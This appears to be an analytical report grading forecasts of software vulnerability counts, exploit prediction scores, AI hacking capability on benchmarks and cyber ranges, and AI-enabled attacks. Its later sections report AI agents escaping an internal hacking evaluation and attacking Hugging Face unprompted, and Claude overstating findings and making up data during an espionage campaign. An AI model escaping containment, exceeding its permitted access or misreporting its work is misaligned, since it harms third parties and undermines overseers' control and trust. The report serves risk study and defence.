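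The 3% figure probably understates the typical error, since forecasts that are too high can offset others that are too low. The paper also reports squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which work out to a typical miss of about 6% for the yearly forecasts and 13% for repeating the previous year's count. That is still a real improvement, but the test periods overlapped heavily and covered only about three separate years. Forecasts for a single product were much worse. The monthly count for Mac OS X regularly jumped between zero and 150.

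### FIRST's yearly forecasts

Leverett now leads the forecasting team at the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a nonprofit that publishes a forecast each February. The table shows its forecasts for 2025 (FIRST, 2025) and 2026 (FIRST, 2026), along with a revision that Gamblin published in May (*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, 2026). The 2026 outcome comes from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, which counts the entries each month.

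| Forecast | Central figure | Range | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST for 2025 | 45,505 | 41,000 to 50,000 | 49,972 | On the upper edge |
| FIRST for 2026 | 59,427 | 30,012 to 117,673 | 109,348 by 5 December | Inside so far |
| Gamblin for 2026 | 65,632 | None | 109,348 by 5 December | Far too low |

The 2025 total is FIRST's own count, reported in Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). It passed the exact upper bound of FIRST's forecast on New Year's Eve but was still 28 short of the rounded bound of 50,000. Other counts were well within the range, at 48,185 in Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) and 47,801 in Epoch AI's data. By Epoch AI's count, FIRST's central forecast was 5% too low, while a forecast that repeated the 2024 total would have been 17% too low.

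FIRST responded to the near miss with a new method and a much wider interval, from about half the central figure to about double it. This was wise, but it made the forecast hard to use for staffing. The count would also have had to fall by more than a third in one year to reach the lower end, although it had risen every year since 2020.

It isn't clear how likely FIRST thought a total above the interval was. FIRST calls it a 90% interval, which would normally leave a 5% chance on each side, but Leverett told Computer Weekly that there was a 10% chance of exceeding 118,000.

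The forecast will probably fail by a small margin. At November's pace, Epoch AI's count will cross the upper bound around 19 December and end the year near 124,000. FIRST's count for 2025 was 4.5% higher than Epoch AI's. If the gap is the same this year, FIRST's count is already about 114,000 and would cross the bound around 11 December.

### Whether AI caused the rise

AI had little to do with the gap between the number of CVEs and FIRST's forecast in the spring. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relayed FIRST's finding that volume was running more than 46% above the original forecast, but Gamblin's figures show that this compares the count with a monthly series that adds up to only 43,757 for the year. The count for January to April was just 2% above a third of FIRST's published annual median.

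Gamblin traced most of the excess to two organisations. GitHub was assigning identifiers to old security advisories that had never had them, and its entries rose from 785 in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 a year later. Entries from VulnCheck, which covers flaws that no other organisation has claimed, rose from 26 to 837. AI had found fewer than 1% of the new flaws. Gamblin concluded that the excess was "not a vulnerability explosion" and fitted a new model to the data up to April.

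| Month of 2026 | Gamblin's forecast | Published | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | 28% |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 | 69% |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 | 160% |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 | 208% |

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find software flaws on its own, and gave trusted partners access to it so they could fix their software. By 22 May, Anthropic said the model had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, many of them not yet public. Emberson (2026) reports in *Disclosed CVEs* that major software makers and open-source projects disclosed about 1,300 flaws of that severity in June, 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos.

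AI is the best explanation for the rise since May, but Epoch AI's monthly totals don't separate the flaws that AI found, so some of the rise may come from cataloguing old flaws. If publication had continued as Gamblin's model predicted, the year would have ended near 66,000, well inside FIRST's interval. Gamblin correctly predicted that AI-assisted auditing would become "structurally significant" in the second half of the year, but his model couldn't include this effect because it was based only on past counts.

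FIRST's longer forecasts already look too low. In *Cybersecurity teams brace for surge in global CVEs in 2026*, Williams (2026) reports FIRST's median forecasts as 51,018 CVEs for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028, with an upper bound near 193,000. A year at November's rate would produce about 207,000 CVEs, which is above that upper bound.

### Which flaws attackers will exploit

Attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities, so a count of vulnerabilities doesn't forecast attacks. FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates each day the probability that attackers will try to exploit each vulnerability with a CVE entry within the next 30 days. According to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026), the 2021 model covered the first 12 months after disclosure, so an old score means little without its date and model version.

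EPSS is a machine-learning model. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the software's vendor, the flaw's age, keywords in its description, its severity ratings, online mentions and any public code for exploiting it. FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or the model, but anyone can download the scores and test them.

FIRST explains, in text reproduced by ThreatCluster, that the outcome data come from sources such as decoy computers and intrusion detectors, which record attempts whether or not they succeed. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean a company with the flaw has a 40% chance of a break-in. To test the model, its developers train it on 12 months of data ending two months before the test, then check how well it predicts those two months.

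A security team can use EPSS by fixing every flaw that scores above some threshold. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that this rule selects, and precision is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. FIRST compared EPSS with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, on 139,473 flaws. Attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of them in October 2023.

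| Rule | Flaws to fix | Share of all flaws | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |
| EPSS of 50% or more | About 2,000 | 1.5% | About 45% | About 85% |

Most organisations can fix only 10% to 15% of their open flaws in a month, so following the CVSS rule would take far more work than they can do. The 10% EPSS rule takes less than a twentieth of that work but misses over a third of the exploited flaws. FIRST recommends no threshold, because the right one depends on how much risk an organisation will accept.

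These figures are for an older version; the current one, version 5, came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above the rest, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. The announcement doesn't give precision or coverage at any threshold, so teams can't assume the 10% rule still performs as it did in 2023.

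Empirical Security trains the model, so an outside test is better evidence than the company's own. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed each flaw's version 4 and CVSS scores 30 days after publication. They took the top 5% of flaws by each score and checked which flaws entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in the following 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later entered the catalogue | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | Expected from a random 5% |
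|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

EPSS clearly outperformed CVSS in 2025. Most flaws on the CVSS list were tied at 9.8, and even the best way of breaking those ties would have caught only nine. The 2026 numbers are too small to show that EPSS got worse, and breaking ties differently could have given CVSS anywhere from one to five.

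In 2025, fewer than 1% of the flaws EPSS selected later entered the catalogue, compared with a precision of 65% in FIRST's example. The catalogue is much shorter than FIRST's record of attempted attacks, and Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded flaws already in the catalogue. FIRST's example covers flaws of every age, probably including many that attackers had been exploiting for years, and those are easy to predict.

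The exclusions also show that a score taken after 30 days comes too late for many flaws. Of the 132 flaws from the 2025 group that entered the catalogue within 210 days, 92 were already there by day 30. EPSS can still help with flaws that enter later. One flaw published on 19 December 2025 scored 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after a month, and it entered the catalogue 52 days later.

The number of exploited flaws has so far risen with the number published. Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026). Using Epoch AI's totals, that is about one in 400 published flaws this year and one in 380 last year. Gamblin found in May that less than 1% of the extra entries from GitHub and VulnCheck needed urgent action, but a small share of a much larger number can still add a lot of work.

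### How likely an incident is

Cyentia, a security research firm, forecasts the chance that an organisation will have a cyber incident in the coming year. In *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts*, the firm fitted its model to data up to an earlier date, forecast the next year and compared the forecast with the data it had held back.

| Forecast from | Result |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | The closest of the three |
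| June 2022 | Predicted a rise but missed how steep it was |
| June 2023 | Caught up with the growth but may have missed a later flattening |

All three outcomes fell inside the model's confidence intervals. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even intervals that contain the outcome only 60% of the time would contain three independent outcomes 22% of the time. Cyentia's article also doesn't state how wide the intervals were, and wider intervals are more likely to contain the outcome.

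A backtest is also easier than a real forecast. The modeller knows how the later years turned out and may unintentionally choose a model that fits them. Victims often report incidents late, so today's record of 2021 is probably more complete than the one a forecaster had at the time. Martinuz and Ceravolo avoided the second problem by reconstructing each score as it stood on the day, and FIRST avoids both by publishing its forecasts in advance.

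Cyentia's model is still a better starting point for an insurer or a board than a vendor's prediction that incidents will "increase", because the model gives a rate and Cyentia has shown where it went wrong. The model doesn't forecast how much an incident will cost.

### Structural breaks

These models get plenty of feedback, unlike forecasts of catastrophes. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence of attackers exploiting around 12,000 flaws every month, so the developers soon find out if the scores are wrong. No single event changes the total much, and most of the conditions that produced the old data still hold over a month or a year.

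The models fail when those conditions change. A lasting change in how the numbers are produced, called a structural break, makes older data a poor guide to new data. It can happen even when the danger stays the same. In February 2024 the Linux project gained the right to assign its own CVE identifiers and began issuing them for thousands of bug fixes, which helped raise that year's CVE total by 40%. Leverett and colleagues found earlier jumps around 2005 and 2017, and their machine-learning models performed best when they used only data from 2017 onward.

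Clearing a backlog causes a temporary jump in the number of published CVEs. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security found at least 1,983 public flaws that had identifiers but no CVE entry. Publishing them all at once would add about 12% to the total for a month like October. The queue method can count such entries, but it can't predict when somebody will decide to clear them.

EPSS also had a break in continuity with version 4, which added thousands of flaws used in ransomware and other malware to its training data. Empirical Security's *EPSS* shows that this changed how much work a given threshold implies. A company that kept its old threshold would have seen its workload change as soon as version 4 took effect, even if attackers had done nothing new.

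New tools are harder to adjust for because they change the actual risk as well as the data. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare patched software with the old version and quickly work out how to exploit the flaw that the patch fixed. If so, a model trained on last year's attacks will overestimate the delay between a patch and the first attack.

A user who compares the forecast with the count every month can often spot a break before the forecaster announces it. If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the months are independent, the chance of seven misses in the same direction is 1 in 64. Real months aren't fully independent, so a short streak proves little, but Gamblin's revised forecast was too low in every month from May to November, by a growing margin. By the end of July, the count had exceeded the forecast by 28%, then 42%, then 69%,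 which gave a security team good reason to stop planning around the forecast.

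## Forecasts of what AI systems can do in cyber attacks

Gamblin's forecast of new software flaws was too low, probably because AI became much better at finding them within a few months. Most others who tried to forecast AI's hacking ability directly also guessed too low. Such capability forecasts are the easiest kind to check.

### The 2025 survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people to forecast AI test scores for the end of the year, mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

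One question was about Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. In each task, the AI system has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The best score stood at 35%, the median forecast was 62%, and the outcome was 82%. The forecasters did better on most of the other tests:

| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise as a share of the actual rise |
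|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 equals human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

Epoch AI described the forecasts as good except for the one on Cybench, but it was then using an OSWorld result of 66.3%. The corrected result is 72.6%, so the OSWorld forecast was also clearly too low.

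A few dozen forecasters explained their answers, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the Cybench miss. Some forecasters focused on how hard the tasks were and didn't extend the existing trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. This second group was forecasting what companies would publish as well as what their models could do, and it overestimated the companies' reluctance to publish.

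For SWE-bench, some forecasters argued that scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. That turned out to describe Cybench better.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium. The median probability was 60%, and OpenAI did raise the rating, for a Brier score of 0.16. Forecasters gave a 65% chance of a similar rise for models acting autonomously and a 30% chance of one for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and both happened. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time. However, three related decisions by one company are a very small sample, and a company's rating reflects its own judgement as well as its models' abilities.

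### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might progress through 2027. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimated that the best American model would have scored 40% on Cybench in December 2024. He predicted 80% for December 2025 and 100% for December 2026.

The forecast of 80% and the outcome of 82% come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. Dean was forecasting the performance of the best model inside the leading company, whether or not the public could use it. He allowed up to ten attempts at each task, with feedback on whether each answer was right, and required the model to cost no more than a human doing the same work. The public scores count only the first attempt.

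Extra attempts can raise a score substantially. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent try has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. So a model that scored 82% on first attempts would probably have scored higher under Dean's rules, unless the cost limit stopped it. His forecast for 2025 was probably a little low. His forecast for 2026 also seems to have come true early, because Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model announced that April, had essentially reached the top of Cybench by June.

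Dean came closer than the survey's median forecast by fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores. The forecasters who went wrong because they considered Cybench hard could have used the same method.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, overall, measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Applying the same discount to the hacking forecast would have made it less accurate, so a forecaster's overall record on AI can be a poor guide to their accuracy on one particular skill.

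### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters have underestimated AI in other fields too. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects they forecast, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probabilities they assigned to results outside hacking that AI systems later achieved.

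| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The averages slightly overstate how wrong the forecasters were. For the three test scores, the threshold is the score AI went on to reach, which nobody knew in 2022. Assuming the figures are chances of a score at least that high, unbiased forecasters would have averaged about 50%, not 100%. The Olympiad was a fixed event, so its result is easier to interpret. The Brier scores for it are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both close to the worst possible.

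The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that the institute could grade. Both expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about every technology. But the individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. A superforecaster's record on elections and wars is therefore a weak reason to trust their view of AI over a trend line.

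### Doubling times

Trend lines are also hard to forecast from because the trend in AI hacking ability has kept getting steeper. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a "time horizon" of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of that length.

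In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With a doubling time of d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | A 16-minute horizon after one year | Growth in two years |
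|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | 8 times |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes | 34 times |

In three months, the implied forecast for a year ahead roughly doubled, and the one for two years ahead more than quadrupled. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one. Mythos Preview was announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and it solved all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

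Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and few experts had been timed on them. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the tests can't show where the newest models would start to fail. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are part of a new, faster trend, and it doesn't present its curve as a prediction.

The February estimate had passed a reasonable check. Leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate was also close to the 4.2 months that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found for software tasks. A trend can fit past data well and agree with independent evidence but still fail to predict how the next model performs.

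Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different method. It combines about fifteen hacking tests into one index and fits a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A company that used the line to schedule its defences would have prepared for a model as good as Mythos Preview by around November 2026, seven months after it arrived in April.

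The index mostly measures exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. There is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was also far better at finding flaws. Companies using it found many more, but they were also spending much more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked free software project, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A forecast that AI will get better at "hacking" can therefore be right about exploit development but still unproven about finding flaws.

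Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes this view partly to results from an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly to tests on which both models were already near the maximum score. Newer tests such as ExploitBench, where models write exploits for real flaws in a browser component, still showed a gap between the two in June, but it didn't last long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench.

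### Simulated networks

A competition task tests one skill at a time. To see whether a model can carry out a whole attack, AISI builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended network, and taking it over requires 32 steps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts.

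AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. This one had none, and it had stronger security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The details come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

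| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate on this network is at least 78%. They don't show what the rate would be on a different network.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". He gave no date or probability, but AISI had built the range with advice from the NCSC and had tested the earlier models itself. AISI was probably as well placed as anyone to guess how long the range would last, yet models solved it the first time AISI tested them.

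AISI also said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Less than two years earlier, the survey's forecasters were debating whether OpenAI would raise its cyber rating from "low" to "medium".

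### Novices, chatbots and agents

Forecasts about who will be able to attack have become outdated just as quickly. RAND ran a randomised trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

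On the easiest of three complete attacks, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the differences in the trial could have been due to chance. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Refusals also hindered participants, and half of those with AI access had at least one request turned down.

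RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The people running it used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. From the RAND trial alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that AI would not turn novices into capable attackers any time soon.

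The second study used newer models, let them act on their own, and didn't recruit novices to operate them, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effects of these changes. But the comparison does show a weakness in forecasts based on the first study, which measured how much AI helps a person carry out an attack. By the time RAND published that trial, the person hardly needed to take part.

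### Whether tests overstate real ability

Even if these scores are accurate, they may be weak evidence about attacks on real companies. A competition task always has a solution, while a real attacker may spend days on a system with no usable flaw. Dean allowed for this by assuming that an average hacking task would take five times as long as a competition task, because a team would have to try about five approaches before one worked.

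The simulated networks were also easier to attack than real ones in important ways. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. The models also began with access to the network. Zero Energy was more realistic, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, the model's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave it a head start.

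Results on real products support the objection. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, asks them to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The model that scored 100% on ExploitBench failed most of the medium and hard challenges here and all of the elite ones. ExploitBench gives the model a description of the flaw, which makes the task much easier, so the 100% score is far from evidence that the model can break into any system.

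But the same table is evidence of real progress, since GPT-6 Astra at least doubled the earlier model's success rate at every level below elite. A forecast depends on both how capable models are today and how fast they are improving, and a test can exaggerate the first while measuring the second accurately.

How much the missing defenders matter depends on the target. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two simulated attacks by CISA's testers, who got into both a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly isolated them, but the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Without a security team, Zero Energy may imitate the government organisation fairly well but the water facility poorly.

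Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and defenders have a 2% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. An attacker who makes no other mistakes gets through 52% of the time (0.98³²). If the chance of being stopped is 10% per step, this falls to 3%. These detection rates are invented, but they show how a model that succeeds every time in a network without defenders could fail nearly every time against an alert team.

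Low costs weaken this defence. At a 3% success rate, an attacker would need about 29 attempts for each success. If each attempt costs $168, the median for runs on Zero Energy, a success costs about $4,900, which is a small sum for a ransomware gang. An attacker who doesn't care which company it breaks into can also move on from the well-defended ones. The NCSC's November report of a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, none of which used new weaknesses, is consistent with this (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

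Some test conditions also make models look weaker than they are. When AISI measures time horizons, it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task. It allows up to 100 million on its ranges, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

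The safeguards are a real barrier for someone using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but they offer less protection once anyone can download and modify a similar model. AISI found in 2025 that such open models were six to ten months behind the best models in hacking ability, and the gap had narrowed when it tested again in 2026. If the 2025 gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open model would match its hacking ability between about June and October 2027. AISI cautions that open models may not reproduce the recent jumps in ability on that schedule.

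Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond, and AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges. Both sides of this argument could forecast now how often GPT-6.2 Astra will take over Zero Energy with a competent security team on duty. If it succeeded in nine runs out of twelve, the missing defenders would have mattered much less than sceptics think. Success in only one run would mean that the perfect score in December was weak evidence of the threat to well-defended companies.

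## Forecasts of AI-enabled attacks and their damage

An AI system that can take over a test network causes harm only if someone uses it against a real network or it escapes the test on its own. Both had happened by July 2026. Forecasters had been predicting AI-enabled attacks for years by then, and their predictions can be checked against three well-documented incidents.

### Three attacks run by AI

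In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its Claude models for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and "a handful" of successful break-ins. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and choosing which data to take. In one example the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

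If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle take on five to ten times as many targets. The actual gain was smaller because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its results.

The second case is a ransomware attack from late June 2026 by an attacker known as JadePuffer. The security company Sysdig considers it the first documented case of ransomware run by an AI agent. According to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026), the agent carried out the intrusion, encrypted data and delivered the ransom note. A person had chosen the victim and set up the servers, and had apparently obtained a database password in an earlier break-in. Sysdig had seen no other victims when the article was published.

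Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, relays a colleague's view that the ransomware's operator looked unskilled. The attacker had stored no decryption keys and given no bitcoin address, so the victim had no way to pay and would not have recovered the files by paying.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that an AI agent system ran the intrusion "end to end". The agents accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models. The company didn't yet know who was behind the attack, but wrote that the incident matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting.

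The attack turned out to come from a test at OpenAI. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, its models had escaped from an internal hacking evaluation and attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve the evaluation's tasks, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later. Anyone grading forecasts on 17 July would probably have recorded an autonomous attack by a criminal or a state, and would have had to correct the entry within the week.

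### The early predictions

All three attacks came long after the period covered by the oldest forecast. In July 2017, Cylance, which sold AI-based security software, polled 100 people at the Black Hat security conference. Cylance's *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017) reports that 62% saw a "high possibility" that hackers could use AI for attacks in the next 12 months. About 32% disagreed, according to TelecomTV's *"Weaponised AI" will be used to carry out cyber attacks*.

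Cylance worded this result differently in its subtitle (the experts believe AI "will be used"), a heading (criminals "will likely" use it) and the text (AI "could be used"). No outcome could prove the "could be used" version wrong. The strongest version, "will be used", is at best unproven, because the poll didn't define AI and the espionage campaign came seven years after the deadline. Even if the 100 respondents were a random sample of the people at the conference, the 62% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

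*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, considered technologies that seemed plausible within about five years. It argued that AI would do work that had needed skilled people, so attackers would no longer have to choose between attacking many targets and attacking each one well. The 2025 campaign fits that description closely, but the report gave no probability or date for such an attack, and its five-year window ended in early 2023. Young and Yung's ransomware paper similarly described how an attack would work without predicting when it would happen.

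### The NCSC's assessments

The NCSC's forecasts are easier to grade because most use the terms of the PHIA yardstick. The agency's January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the next two years. Its successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025.

Much of the evidence about the second assessment comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they aren't typical. The cases can show that something has happened, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

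| Published | Judgement | NCSC's term | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI appear before 2025 | Unlikely | The espionage campaign came in September 2025 | Right |
| January 2024 | AI helps attackers identify valuable data to steal | Highly likely | Claude sorted stolen data by its value to the spies | Right |
| January 2024 | AI gives skilled states minimal help in moving through a network | None | Claude did most of this work in the same campaign | Wrong in at least one case |
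| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | No measure of AI's share | Ungradable |
| May 2025 | AI intrusion tools reach more kinds of attacker | Highly likely | Anthropic found agents at work for every class of attacker it investigated | Right |
| May 2025 | In the near term, only highly capable states can use AI's full potential in advanced operations | None | A hacktivist and several criminals each ran campaigns against many victims | Doubtful |
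| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | The Hugging Face breach | Depends on the reading |

The main judgement in the NCSC's first assessment, that AI would increase attacks, is also the hardest to check. The NCSC suggested a test, writing that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations "will indicate" that attackers have harnessed AI. By that test, any bad year for cybercrime counts as evidence of AI use, even if the cause was that gangs got better at deceiving help desks. The assessment also expected novices to gain most in phishing and similar deception. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, email phishing became rarer while voice phishing rose, but the figures don't show how many of the calls used AI.

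The NCSC stated its forecast more firmly in its publicity than in its assessment. It wrote in the assessment that AI would "likely" contribute to the ransomware threat, which means a probability of 55% to 75%. In the accompanying press release, it wrote that AI "is expected to increase" that threat and gave no probability.

The second assessment called the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled people would need to "remain in the loop". All three attacks happened before 2027.

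| Attack | Who chose the target | People's part after that | Meets the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | People | Approved the main steps | No |
| JadePuffer, June 2026 | A person | Supplied the servers and a password | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents | None | Yes, unless only deliberate attacks count |

"Unlikely" in the NCSC's forecast means a probability of 25% to 35%. The forecast's Brier score is between 0.42 and 0.56 if the Hugging Face breach counts, and between 0.06 and 0.12 if nothing qualifies by the deadline. The breach should probably count, because the forecast is mainly about capability and the agents had no human help once they were loose. The NCSC wrote about the "development" of such attacks and whether they would *need* skilled people. As a forecast of what criminals and states would do, it has been accurate so far, since Anthropic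 found in September 2026 that people were still setting the targets and reviewing the stolen data.

Both documents warned that unexpected technical advances could undermine their forecasts. The first assumed no breakthrough in "transformative AI" and said this assumption needed regular review. The second said that "technical surprise is likely".

### The flood of software flaws

In May 2025 the NCSC also judged it highly likely that the most significant AI development in cyber security would be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws. The time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it had already fallen to days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten it further.

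The expected flaws did appear, and Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November 2026 that major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. He said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

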